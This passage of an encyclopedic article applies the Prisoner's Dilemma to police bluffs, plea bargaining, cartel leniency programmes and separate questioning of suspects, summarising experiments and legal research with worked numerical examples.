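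Norris and Redlich conclude that the bluff makes confessions less reliable. Overall, 44 per cent of guilty students and 21 per cent of innocent ones confessed in the second study, so the ratio of true to false confession rates fell from 2.9 to 2.1. But the ratio fell mostly because guilty students confessed less often, and the comparison is between two separate groups. The bluff did not produce more true confessions, although that is the usual reason for using it.

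The experiment does not show whether innocent students refused to confess because they disliked lying or because they expected to be acquitted. Some accepted twenty-five years rather than confess when they thought the friend had confessed, apparently on principle. Others may not have believed the 90 per cent figure, since innocent people often expect the truth to come out. In both studies, more than four-fifths of students made the same choice that they expected the friend to make or believed the friend had made, which suggests that they treated the problem as a coordination game. Because none of the students faced prison, the differences between conditions are better evidence than the rates themselves.

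### Plea bargaining as a way of sorting defendants

In 1983, Grossman and Katz used the difference in trial prospects to defend plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. They argued that if trials convict the guilty more often than the innocent, a suitable offer will attract only the guilty.

Silva (2015), in *The optimal design of a criminal justice system*, gives an example in which a trial would convict a guilty suspect three times in four and an innocent one half the time. If the sentence is ten years, the guilty suspect expects seven and a half years at trial and the innocent one expects five. Provided that suspects care only about the expected sentence, a plea offer between those figures, such as seven years, would attract only the guilty, so accepting it would prove guilt.

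Silva also shows how to protect the innocent further. Suppose the court demands stronger evidence, so that it convicts half of the guilty and a quarter of the innocent, but raises the sentence to fifteen years. The guilty still expect seven and a half years, while the innocent now expect three and three-quarters. But fifteen years is more than the crime deserves, and Silva doubts that a society should accept this.

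An offer below five years would also attract innocent defendants, and a prosecutor who mainly wants to avoid trials has a reason to make such an offer. Friedman, in *In Defense of Plea Bargaining*, sets out the sorting argument but concedes that the real American system probably does not make verdicts more accurate and may make them less so. Bibas (2004), in *Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial*, challenges scholars who think that plea bargains mostly reflect the likely result of a trial.

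Sorting fails when innocent defendants have as much to fear from a trial as guilty ones, which can happen after a false confession. According to figures that Norris and Redlich cite, 54.5 per cent of exonerated people who had pleaded guilty had also falsely confessed, compared with 13 per cent of those who had gone to trial. A false confession that the police obtained by bluffing can therefore lead to a false guilty plea.

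Even when sorting works, innocent people who refuse the offer still risk conviction at trial. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, quotes the Registry's account of Sherman Townsend, who turned down a plea deal over a Minneapolis burglary and was convicted at trial in 1998. The man who had identified him later said he had committed the burglary himself and named Townsend to confuse the police.

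The sorting argument also requires the prosecutor to keep prosecuting people who refuse. If every guilty defendant accepts the offer, everyone who refuses is innocent, and the prosecutor has no reason to gather evidence against them. But if the prosecutor will not gather evidence, guilty defendants should refuse too. Silva discusses several models with this problem, in which typically only some of the guilty confess and the rest go to trial with the innocent.

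### One prosecutor and many defendants

Prosecutors obtain many guilty pleas even though they have the resources to try very few cases. If all defendants refused to plead guilty, the prosecutor would have to drop most of the charges or offer much lighter sentences. In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) argue that prosecutors get these pleas by dealing with defendants one at a time, in a known order of priority.

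Suppose there are ten defendants, each certain to get ten years at trial, and the prosecutor can hold only one trial. If all ten refuse to plead guilty, one serves ten years and the others go free, an average of one year each. But suppose the prosecutor announces the order in which defendants who refuse will be considered for trial, and offers everyone nine years for pleading guilty. The first defendant on the list accepts, because refusing would mean a trial and ten years. The second is now at the top of the list and accepts for the same reason, and so on down to the tenth. All ten serve nine years, and the prosecutor never holds a trial.

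This is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, because only the first defendant has a dominant strategy. Each of the others has reason to settle only if they know the order and expect everyone ahead of them to settle. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar therefore say that the priorities must be public, although a prosecutor with more resources can be vaguer about them. Serious charges usually come first, so most defendants can guess roughly where they are in the order.

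The defendants rarely manage to resist together, because most do not know each other and they cannot sign an enforceable contract to refuse. Fear of retaliation deters them less than it deters informers, since a defendant can plead guilty without the others finding out. Simple Justice's *Plea Bargaining 201* (2009) objected that the model leaves out the defence lawyer. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's 2010 article does consider lawyers, and mentions public defenders in New York whose clients refused to plead guilty to forgery until prosecutors became more lenient. They think such joint refusals are hard to sustain, because each lawyer owes loyalty to the individual client, and the client at the top of the list would do better to settle.

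This argument applies whether or not the defendants are guilty. Ten pleas from ten people show that the threat was credible. Innocent defendants could even upset the scheme. If the first defendant is innocent and a court would convict only half of the time, refusing a nine-year plea offer is sensible. That defendant then uses up the only trial, and the other nine can safely refuse. The prosecutor can prevent this by offering less than five years, but a guilty defendant would accept that too, so the plea would no longer distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

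Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar do not conclude that plea bargaining is bad for defendants overall. They think that without it, governments would probably give prosecutors more money or make trials cheaper.

### Whom prosecutors reward

*Deterrence with Multiple Defendants* (Kobayashi, 1992) shows that a prosecutor's best offer to a defendant depends on how likely the defendant is to be convicted without a deal and how much the defendant's evidence could raise the chance of convicting a partner. If the defendants who are easiest to convict also have the most evidence to offer, the most culpable one may get the lightest penalty. Competition authorities make a similar trade when they forgive a cartel member in return for evidence.

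Silva points out that this literature generally assumes all the defendants are guilty and studies how best to punish them. If some may be innocent, a reward for useful testimony has the same defect as a reward for confessing. An accomplice's statement may also be true about the accomplice but false about the person accused.

Norris and Redlich describe a case in which a guilty man who testified received a shorter sentence than an innocent man who would not confess. In 1986, two men raped a thirteen-year-old girl in Conroe, Texas. Steve Thomas named Arthur Mumphrey as one of them and agreed to testify in return for a fifteen-year sentence. Mumphrey insisted that he was innocent, went to trial and received thirty-five years. He had served almost eighteen when DNA tests excluded him and implicated Thomas.

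Some experimental evidence suggests that rewards can make testimony worse. Norris and Redlich cite a 2010 study by Swanner and Beike of informants who had some allegiance to a suspect. Incentives made these informants more likely to report falsely that the suspect had confessed, but did not increase the rate of true reports.

In real cases, courts have sometimes believed such reports. The Death Penalty Information Center's *False and Contaminated Confessions Prevalent in Death Row Exonerations* (2025) counts ten capital cases, all later overturned on DNA evidence, in which prison informants falsely testified that the defendant had confessed to them. The National Registry of Exonerations recorded perjury or false accusation in 106 of its 147 cases for 2024 (72 per cent). That category is much wider than rewarded testimony because it also covers lies by officials and supposed victims.

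The Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025 by April 2026, according to The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026). Levy quotes the Registry's finding that officials had tampered with witnesses in 42 of them. Some false accusations therefore come from pressure by the questioner, and better rewards alone would not prevent them.

### What to offer a group of suspects

Silva (2019), in *If We Confess Our Sins*, asks what a questioner should offer when there are many suspects and at most one is guilty. The best scheme lets every suspect confess before the investigation begins, in return for a fixed, reduced penalty. The questioner then investigates and judges those who did not confess. Unlike in the prison story, nobody gets a lighter sentence for accusing someone else. A credible confession helps because it clears all the other suspects.

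The 2015 draft, which allows for more than one guilty suspect, shows how large the benefit can be. It assumes that each suspect knows only whether they are guilty, that the evidence tends to point towards the guilty, and that no penalty may exceed what the crime deserves. In an example with two suspects, where one's guilt is unrelated to the other's, a trial alone gives an innocent suspect an expected punishment of one quarter of the full penalty and a guilty suspect three quarters. Offering a chance to confess does not change these figures.

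If each suspect's guilt almost determines the other's, the expected punishments are about one sixth and five sixths with a trial alone, and close to zero and one when suspects can also confess. The gain comes entirely from what one suspect's answer reveals about the other.

To achieve this, the questioner has to keep two promises. One is to treat confessors leniently even though they are certainly guilty. The other is to punish people who refused to confess if the evidence against them is strong enough, even though only the innocent refuse. Without that threat, the guilty would refuse too. Silva thinks the law can enforce leniency, as it already does in some plea agreements, but thinks a society is unlikely to accept punishing people it knows to be innocent.

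If the questioner can promise only leniency, inviting confessions still does better than a trial alone, but some of the guilty no longer confess. If the questioner can promise neither, the scheme is no better than a trial.

Berg and Kim (2018), in *Plea bargaining with multiple defendants and its deterrence effect*, also find that plea offers to several defendants do not always separate the guilty from the innocent. Whether they do depends on how the system weighs convicting an innocent person against acquitting a guilty one.

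Evidence that can expose lies may make up for the lack of binding promises. In *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2021), the suspect has some idea of how strong the evidence is, but the questioner knows exactly. The questioner reveals evidence during the conversation and can choose to forgive a lie. Ispano and Vida prove that this approach can achieve the same result as the best scheme with binding promises.

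## Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. Outsiders find it hard to prove that a cartel exists, but each member usually holds evidence that could convict the others. Competition authorities therefore offer leniency, waiving or reducing the penalty for a member that confesses and hands over its evidence. This is probably the closest any public authority has come to setting up a Prisoner's Dilemma on purpose. The authorities publish the terms in advance, and figures exist on how many firms accept them.

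### The terms of the offer

A firm that wants leniency goes through roughly these steps:

1. It goes to the authority and admits that it took part in the cartel.
2. The authority checks whether another member has already come forward, and how much it knows from other sources.
3. The firm hands over its evidence, such as minutes of meetings and emails between the members, and helps with the case against them.
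4. If the firm was first, it pays no fine. Later firms pay a reduced fine or the full one.

Because a firm has to bring documents, a false confession is harder to make here than in a police station.

The US Department of Justice started its leniency programme in 1978 and rewrote it in 1993. According to Harrington (2008), in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs*, a firm that qualifies pays no government fine, and its staff escape both fines and prison. Since 1993 a firm has been able to qualify even after an investigation has begun, as long as the Department has not heard about the conduct from anyone else. Only one firm in each cartel can therefore get amnesty. Recipients include Rhône-Poulenc, which had fixed vitamin prices, and the auction house Christie's. Later firms can still negotiate a discount, which a Department official put at up to 25 or 30 per cent in 2013.

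The European Union introduced its leniency programme in 1996. Motta and Polo (2003) describe the original terms in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*. A firm that came forward before an inquiry got 75 to 100 per cent off its fine. The reduction was 50 to 75 per cent if an investigation had begun but had not yet found enough to support a case, and 10 to 50 per cent for partial help, such as not contesting the facts. A 2006 notice gives the first firm full immunity. The next firm to add significant evidence gets 30 to 50 per cent off, the one after that 20 to 30 per cent, and any others up to 20 per cent. These terms cover only fines on firms, because EU competition law has no criminal penalties.

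### A cartel with two members

Suppose firms A and B have been fixing prices, and a conviction would bring each a fine of $100 million. If neither confesses, the authority still has a 10 per cent chance of convicting both. If it fails, the cartel survives and earns each firm another $30 million. A confession ends the cartel and ensures that both firms are convicted, but the first firm to confess pays no fine. If both confess, each is equally likely to be first, so each has an expected fine of $50 million.

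Mutual silence is then worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = $17 million to each firm. The results, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A: +17, B: +17 | A: −100, B: 0 |
| **A confesses** | A: 0, B: −100 | A: −50, B: −50 |

This is a coordination game, in which A and B each do best by making the same choice as the other. Silence is the best reply to silence even though the authority has offered to waive the whole fine. A should stay silent if it thinks B is more than about 75 per cent likely to do the same.

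If the chance of conviction rises to 40 per cent, each firm expects to lose $22 million when both stay silent (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100 = −22). A lone confessor still loses nothing, so confession is now dominant. Both firms confess and each expects to lose $50 million, which makes this a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

More generally, let *c* be the chance of conviction without a confession, *F* the fine, *V* the profit from continuing to collude, and *s* the share of the fine that a lone confessor still has to pay. Confession is the best reply to silence when

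*c* > (*V* + *sF*)/(*V* + *F*).

In the example, with the fine waived completely, confessing is worthwhile only if the chance of conviction is above 30/130, or 23 per cent. If the first confessor still had to pay half the fine, the chance would have to be above 62 per cent. Without leniency, confessing would never be worthwhile.

Harrington's model has a simpler version of this condition. His firms have stopped colluding by the time they decide whether to confess, so they have no future profit to protect. A firm confesses alone if the chance of conviction is greater than the share of the fine it would still pay after confessing.

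Motta and Polo show why a cartel that is still operating needs a larger discount. A one-time offender facing a 40 per cent chance of a $100 million fine should confess if offered a fine below $40 million. A member of the cartel in the example would need a fine below $22 million, because confessing also means giving up the profits it could have made if the authority had failed.

A firm may also confess because it fears its partner will. Harrington, in *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, studies cartel members who each have their own view of how strong the authority's case is. A firm that thinks the case is weak may still apply for leniency, in case another firm thinks it is strong and confesses first. An authority can therefore get more confessions by making each firm worry that the others will confess.

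When firms apply for leniency is some evidence that the authority's own case matters. The economists Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of US leniency applications came after the Department of Justice had opened an investigation. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, examined 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that firms often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. By then they have no collusive profits left to lose. The delays also suggest that the "race" to confess is often slow.

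### Why a cheap confession can help a cartel

Leniency makes confessing more attractive to a firm already in a cartel, but it may also make joining one less risky. Suppose a cartel earns each member an extra $10 million a year, and each year there is a one in five chance of an investigation that is certain to convict. In a year with an investigation, each member earns nothing extra and pays a $60 million fine. On average each firm loses $4 million a year (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60), so the cartel is not worth joining. If every member could confess as soon as an investigation began and pay only $10 million, each would gain an average of $6 million a year, so they could plan from the start to collude and then confess.

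Motta and Polo conclude that leniency is still worth offering if the authority has too few staff to prevent cartels in other ways. Confessions interrupt more cartels and shorten investigations, so the staff can open more of them. In that case the authority should waive the fine completely. In their model it must also accept confessions after an investigation has begun, because firms that were willing to collude have no reason to confess until their risk of conviction rises. But if the authority has so few resources that investigations seldom end in conviction, firms will stay silent whatever it offers.

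Harrington identifies two effects of leniency that work against the cartel. One is that cheating becomes more profitable, because a firm can undercut the agreed price to take its partners' customers and report the cartel at the same time to escape the fine.

Leniency can also start a race to the courthouse. Suppose the cartel of A and B has already collapsed, and the chance of conviction is 45 per cent. If the first firm to confess must pay half of its $100 million fine, confessing alone costs $50 million and mutual silence costs each firm an expected $45 million, so both can stay silent. If the authority reduces the first confessor's share to 40 per cent, confessing alone costs $40 million, and confession becomes the dominant strategy for both firms. When both confess, one pays $40 million and the other $100 million, so each expects to pay $70 million, which is $25 million more than if both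 had stayed silent under the less generous offer.

It would not do so if the authority's case were much stronger. With an 80 per cent chance of conviction, both firms would confess under either rule, and the more generous rule would reduce the expected penalty from $75 million to $70 million. The net effect therefore depends on how often each situation arises. Harrington finds that waiving the whole fine for the first confessor is best under fairly plausible conditions, for instance when there are at least three firms and all probabilities of conviction are equally likely. He constructed an example in which the confessor should pay 57 per cent of the fine, but he calls it extreme, and full leniency would have worked almost as well.

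He also finds that only the first firm to report should receive leniency. A firm that cheats and reports while the others are still colluding will always be first, so a discount for later firms doesn't encourage cheating and reduces the penalty for staying in the cartel. In an earlier version of Motta and Polo's model, by contrast, the authority does better if it also offers leniency to later firms. The difference probably comes from their assumption that the authority cannot convict a firm that has cheated on its cartel. Such a firm has no use for leniency, which removes one of the main reasons for favouring the first confessor.

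The authority could go further and pay the first confessor. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward the first member or manager who brings hard information about an undetected cartel. Harrington summarises an earlier model by Spagnolo in which the first firm to confess receives the fines that the others pay. In the model, this prevents cartels even if the authority has no chance of convicting anyone without a confession. In the two-firm example, a lone confessor would receive $100 million, compared with the $30 million it could earn by continuing to collude. Motta and Polo considered such payments politically unrealistic.

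### Discounts that shrink down the queue

The case for giving leniency only to the first confessor is weaker if one confession may not be enough to convict everyone else. Suppose two parties committed an offence together, and each faces a $100 million fine if convicted. The chance of conviction is 40 per cent if both stay silent. If one confesses, the other's chance rises to 70 per cent. The other party would rather take that chance than confess second and pay the full fine. But if the first to confess pays $30 million and the second pays $65 million, both should confess immediately. Each then expects to pay $47.5 million, compared with $40 million if both had stayed silent.

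Landeo and Spier (2020) study such schemes in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* and show that the policy with the greatest deterrent effect gives larger discounts to those who confess earlier, and that everyone then confesses promptly. The expected fine rises with the size of the group, which discourages large illegal enterprises. In the example, adding a third party who confessed last and paid at least $65 million would raise the average fine.

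Their model covers short-term offences, so it leaves out the future profits that keep a cartel together. It can also have more than one equilibrium, and the best set of discounts depends on which one the parties would settle on. An authority that expects the parties to trust each other has to make silence unattractive even to a party who is sure the others will stay silent.

*Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) tested the scheme in the laboratory with groups whose members could report themselves for a reduced sanction. Participants reported promptly under both mild and strong leniency. This is better evidence of a race to report among people who offend together once than among firms that have colluded for years.

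### Whether leniency reduces the number of cartels

The number of confessions is a poor measure of a leniency programme's success, because nobody knows how many cartels there are. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority discovers 10 per cent of them each year. If leniency doubles the rate of discovery, the authority will find 20 in the first year. If the higher risk then reduces the number of cartels to 40, it will find eight a year. A fall in discoveries could therefore mean that there are fewer cartels or that firms have stopped confessing.

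Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used this pattern to look for an effect in the United States. He modelled how discoveries should change over time and applied the model to every federal cartel indictment and information (a charge brought without a grand jury) over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency both exposing more cartels and deterring new ones. But Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) point out in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* that Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced its programme in 1996. They add that fewer cartels may not mean lower prices, and that studies of this kind cannot measure prices.

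Bigoni and colleagues therefore created markets in the laboratory, where they could see every cartel. They paired 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome as competing firms. In each period, the two could agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel, and then each chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but a player who undercut a partner charging 9 could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

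In three of the four main versions, an undetected cartel had a 10 per cent chance of discovery in each period, and if it was discovered, each member was fined 200 points. A player could also report the cartel, secretly before seeing the other's price or publicly afterwards. In the fines-only version, a player who reported still paid the full fine. In the leniency version, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and in the rewards version that player also received the partner's 200-point fine. If both players reported in the leniency or rewards version, each paid half the fine.

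| | No law | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with a cartel | 96.1% | 58.3% | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| Cartel periods with a report | Not possible | 9.2% | 50.7% | 93.7% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Leniency cut the frequency of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Most confessions came from players who were cheating anyway. Of those who undercut the agreed price under leniency, 70 per cent also reported the cartel secretly, which protected them from the fine. Players who wanted the cartel to continue had little reason to report it, because the expected fine of 20 points per period was much less than the 80 extra points they earned at the best cartel price.

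The cartels that survived were harder to break. Players undercut the agreed price less often under leniency than with no law, and the average price was about the same. Bigoni and colleagues think this is because a secret report destroyed trust and started a long price war. After cheating on an established cartel, players earned an average of 119 points per period under leniency and 160 with fines alone. However, some of the high cartel price is an artefact, because a report ended the cartel and the low prices that followed were counted as prices outside it.

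With fines alone, some players used confession to punish cheating. When only the partner had undercut the agreed price, 29 per cent of players reported the cartel publicly, although they lost 200 points too. The option to confess helped players hold each other to the agreed price. When the researchers ran another version in Rome without this option, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

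Rewards were the only policy that lowered average prices compared with no law. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the period in which they formed them. No pair took turns collecting the reward, although they could have done so without losing anything on average. But some players seem to have formed a cartel only to report their partner, so the reward itself encouraged some of the offences that players confessed to. Real firms would find it harder to set up a cartel for this purpose than two strangers who only have to press a button.

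### How many firms apply now

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in its competition database now have a leniency programme. Applications for leniency fell by 58 per cent in OECD member jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, according to *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (OECD, 2023). They then recovered, and the OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016.

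Applications recovered by 23 per cent in 2022 and 58 per cent in 2023, then fell by 20 per cent in 2024. If the two sets of figures cover the same jurisdictions, there were roughly 300 applications in 2024. The yearly changes since 2015, which exclude the United States, together imply a fall of more than a third.

The pandemic accounts for some of the decline. In 2020, when officials could not easily visit companies, surprise inspections fell by 64 per cent and leniency applications by 46 per cent. But applications were already falling, and the OECD has discussed several other explanations. New programmes may attract a burst of applications that later fades, and past cases may have deterred firms from forming cartels. Authorities may have come to rely on leniency and put less effort into finding cartels themselves, which would make it safer for members to stay silent. Cartels have become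 more complicated, so cooperating with an investigation costs more. The threat of prison may lead some firms to confess and others to guard more carefully against defectors.

Another possible reason is that customers can sue a firm that has confessed. If customers in the two-firm example could claim $50 million from each convicted firm, and leniency gave no protection, the chance of conviction needed to make confession dominant would rise from 23 to 44 per cent. US law allows customers to claim three times their losses, which would raise this threshold to 64 per cent. A 2004 law partly solved the problem by limiting claims against a firm with amnesty to the customers' actual losses, which would lower the threshold in the example to 29 per cent.

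The data do not establish how much private damages claims contributed to the fall in leniency applications. An OECD column in Competition Policy International (2022) found that the fall had accelerated in several places that had recently made such claims easier. But applications fell about as steeply in the United States, where such claims have been common for much longer. Authorities were also opening fewer investigations on their own initiative over the same period, which would have reduced the pressure to confess even if damages had stayed the same.

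Some authorities are trying to depend less on firms coming forward. In 2019 the OECD recommended that governments combine leniency with active detection methods, such as analysing public procurement data. The United States has begun to pay individual whistleblowers, who can now receive up to 30 per cent of a fine that exceeds $1 million, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. In January 2026 the Department of Justice made its first award, $1 million for information about bid-rigging on an online auction platform for used vehicles.

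## Questioning parties separately and comparing their stories

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders spy on a married woman bathing in her garden and threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses, and they testify that they saw her with a young man under a tree. She is about to be executed when Daniel insists on questioning the elders separately and asks each one which tree it was. One names a mastic, which is little more than a shrub, and the other names an evergreen oak. Susanna goes free, and the elders are executed instead.

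Unlike the prosecutor in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who separates the suspects to tempt each of them to confess, Daniel separates the elders to see whether their accounts match. He offers neither elder a reward for betraying the other, and his method does not need a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both elders want to give the same answer, so they are in a coordination game with one equilibrium for each kind of tree they could name. They fail because neither can find out what the other will say. A little more preparation would have helped them, but loyalty and fear of revenge, which can defeat a prosecutor's offer, would not.

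Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) write in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* that police traditionally separate suspects to make them more anxious and less able to plan their answers.

### The chance that two liars agree

Honest parties can answer an unexpected question by remembering the event, while liars have only what they rehearsed and what they can guess about each other's answers. Suppose a questioner asks two liars five questions they did not foresee, each with four equally plausible answers. The liars have a 1 in 4 chance of matching on each question, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all five.

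Usually some replies are more obvious than others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Liars can use focal answers like these too, and two who reasoned identically would match every time. If instead each independently has a 70 per cent chance of picking the same obvious reply, they match on a question at least 49 per cent of the time and on all five at least 2.8 per cent of the time, almost thirty times as often as before.

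Honest pairs sometimes disagree, so the questioner also has to decide how many mismatches to allow. Suppose honest pairs match on 90 per cent of questions:

| | All five answers match | At least four match |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pair | 59% | 92% |
| Liars with four equally plausible replies | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Liars with an obvious reply | at least 3% | at least 18% |

A questioner who requires all five answers to match would wrongly reject 41 per cent of honest pairs. Allowing one mismatch reduces this to 8 per cent, but lets many more liars pass if the questions have obvious answers.

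"I don't remember" is a focal answer to almost any question, but *Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, notes that it will arouse suspicion if the question concerns a central part of the event. The best questions are therefore about things that an honest person could hardly have missed and liars would not have thought to prepare. Daniel's question was good because nobody who had watched the scene would confuse a mastic with an oak.

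### Why rehearsed stories match

*Partners in crime* (Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson, 2003), one of the first experiments on pairs, compared ten pairs who had a true alibi with ten who had invented one. The researchers interviewed each person separately, twice. The lying pairs' accounts agreed more than the honest pairs' did, contrary to the expectation that separate questioning exposes liars through contradictions. Honest people were also more likely to add new details in the second interview.

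According to the "repeat vs. reconstruct" hypothesis, liars try to repeat what they agreed to say, while honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, and memories lose, gain and change details. Two honest people may also have noticed different things.

Observers tend to assume the reverse. In *Deception among pairs* (Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson, 2003), 120 students judged whether pairs like these were lying. They most often cited whether the two accounts agreed, but none of the cues they used helped much. Their accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 70 per cent, according to Vernham and colleagues, and students who saw more of the statements did no better.

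In *Counter-Interrogation Strategies among Small Cells of Suspects* (2013), 126 people worked in groups of three, half of them on a mock crime and half on a neutral task. The liars most often said they had tried to reveal little and stay consistent, while the others had mostly tried to be honest. Real groups prepare in similar ways. Vernham and colleagues describe an Al Qaeda training manual, found by police in Manchester in 2000, that told members to practise answers to a list of likely questions. If an interrogator claimed that another member had talked, they were to agree but add nothing. That would limit what a questioner could learn by falsely claiming that a partner had confessed.

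### Questions the liars did not expect

In an earlier article also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested whether unexpected questions would expose a rehearsed story. Some pairs had lunch together in a restaurant, while others only pretended to have done so. All had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone. The interviewer began with predictable questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant, then asked questions about space and time, such as where the nearest diners had been sitting and which of the two had finished eating first. Finally, each person had to sketch the restaurant's layout.

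The answers to the predictable questions were no use for telling the honest pairs from the liars. The answers about space and the sketches were more useful, because the liars' versions were less alike. The lawyers' blog Bennett & Bennett (2009) gives the detailed results:

| What the researchers compared | Honest people correctly identified | Liars correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about space | 60% | 80% |
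| Sketches of the restaurant | 80% | 75% |

A reader of the blog pointed out that these rates are less impressive when most people are honest. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pairs are lying and the same rates apply. The spatial questions would catch 80 of the lying pairs but also wrongly accuse 360 honest ones, so 82 per cent of the accused would be honest. With the sketches, 71 per cent of the accused would still be honest. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate further but should not be treated as proof of lying.

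Experiments with larger groups gave mixed support to the explanation. In *Discriminating between true and false intent among small cells of suspects*, Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2014) had 232 people plan either a mock crime or something innocent, in groups of two or four. When an interviewer asked what they intended to do, the lying groups' answers were as consistent as the honest groups'. When the interviewer unexpectedly asked how they had made the plan, the honest groups' answers were more consistent.

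Mac Giolla and Granhag reported two similar experiments in *Detecting False Intent Amongst Small Cells of Suspects* (2015), with 132 and 123 people in groups of three. Honest groups again agreed more than liars, but this time on the expected questions as well. This supports comparing accounts in general, but gives less reason to attribute the difference to surprise. It also conflicts with the 2003 result, in which the liars agreed more. Honest groups may match better when describing a plan they have just made together than when each member recalls a past event, though the experiments did not test this.

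A questioner who already has some evidence can also disrupt a rehearsed story by choosing when to reveal it. In *Small Cells of Suspects* (2014), 126 people took the role of guilty or innocent suspects and answered questions about a mock theft. Interviewers disclosed the evidence early, late, or late and in stages, with each piece stronger and more precise than the last. Disclosure in stages worked best. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence, themselves and each other more than innocent suspects did, probably because each guilty suspect had to adjust the story without knowing how the others were adjusting theirs.

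### How well the method has held up

Vernham and colleagues found 20 studies of how groups lie in interviews, 13 of which questioned the members separately. Researchers who used the agreement within groups to tell liars from honest people were right between about 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Most of the studies used pairs, so less is known about larger groups.

Research on people questioned alone gives some reason for caution about unexpected questions. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students do a task that involved fetching boxes from across a university campus, and another 60 pretend that they had. Ten trained interviewers then questioned them. Unexpected questions did not help the interviewers do better than chance at telling the two groups apart, but they did help other people who read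 the transcripts later. This may be less of a problem with two parties, because the questioner has to compare their answers after the interviews anyway.

Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute over the combined evidence. In a meta-analysis, Vrij and colleagues reported 71 per cent accuracy for a family of techniques that includes unexpected questions, compared with 56 per cent for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that the 71 per cent combined the accuracy of statistical sorting of coded transcripts (78 per cent) with that of human judges (62 per cent). According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a later review, Levine's group also found that the most favourable results came from the least reliable data.

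The results from the restaurant experiment are closer to the statistical kind, since they depend on scoring how much the answers overlapped. Such scoring can overstate accuracy if researchers choose the cutoff between liars and truth-tellers after seeing the answers. A detective would have to choose the cutoff beforehand and would probably be less accurate.

Some later experiments found no effect. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars who had planned to install a computer virus gave answers as plausible and detailed as those of people with an innocent plan. In *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*, Tache, Warmelink and colleagues (2023) tested recent migrants to the UK and found no difference between liars and honest people in the language or details they measured. Neither study compared one person's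 account with another's, so they are only indirect evidence about pairs. But they cast doubt on the idea that liars generally struggle with unexpected questions.

### When honest accounts differ and false ones agree

Questions about obscure details may surprise liars, but honest people forget such details too. Sakrisvold (2022), in *Come lie with me*, studied pairs in which one person gave an alibi and the other supported it. Both honest and lying pairs agreed less about less noticeable details, but agreement fell considerably more among honest pairs. Interview tactics meant to improve memory did not help tell the two groups apart.

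Sakrisvold also distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. If one witness mentions the music and the other mentions the food, their accounts overlap very little but could both be true. If one says they sat by the door and the other says they sat at the back, at least one is wrong. In an experiment with written accounts, readers were less likely to believe pairs who contradicted each other, but did not mind low overlap. The readers' judgment seems sensible, although many experiments on pairs measure overlap rather than contradictions.

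Liars can also describe a real event that happened at another time. Two people who need an alibi for Tuesday could describe a lunch they had together on Monday. They would agree about the seating, the food and the other diners because, like honest people, they would be remembering a real meal. The questioner would have to ask about something particular to Tuesday, such as the weather or the day's menu. Vrij and colleagues suggest that unexpected questions should be immune to countermeasures because liars cannot prepare for what they do not anticipate, but liars who have read about the restaurant experiment could anticipate a question about seating and agree on a plan.

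Two honest people can be wrong in the same way. If a restaurant's clock is an hour slow, two diners may give the same wrong time for their lunch. They may also repeat a detail that an officer let slip, as happens in many false confessions. Agreement is evidence that two accounts have a common source, which may be the event itself, a rehearsal, a rumour or the questioner.

A questioner can instead interview the parties together. Vernham and colleagues report that honest pairs interviewed together prompt and correct each other, and finish each other's sentences, more often than lying pairs do. Tache and colleagues cite an experiment by Jundi and colleagues in which pairs built a timeline of an event together. The researchers could correctly classify 71 per cent of the honest pairs and 87 per cent of the lying ones. But liars interviewed together can hear each other's answers, so the questioner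 cannot check whether they would have given the same answers separately.

### Two passengers with the same luggage

The traveler's dilemma, published by the economist Kaushik Basu in 1994, shows what can go wrong when a questioner compares the parties' answers to decide how much to pay each of them.

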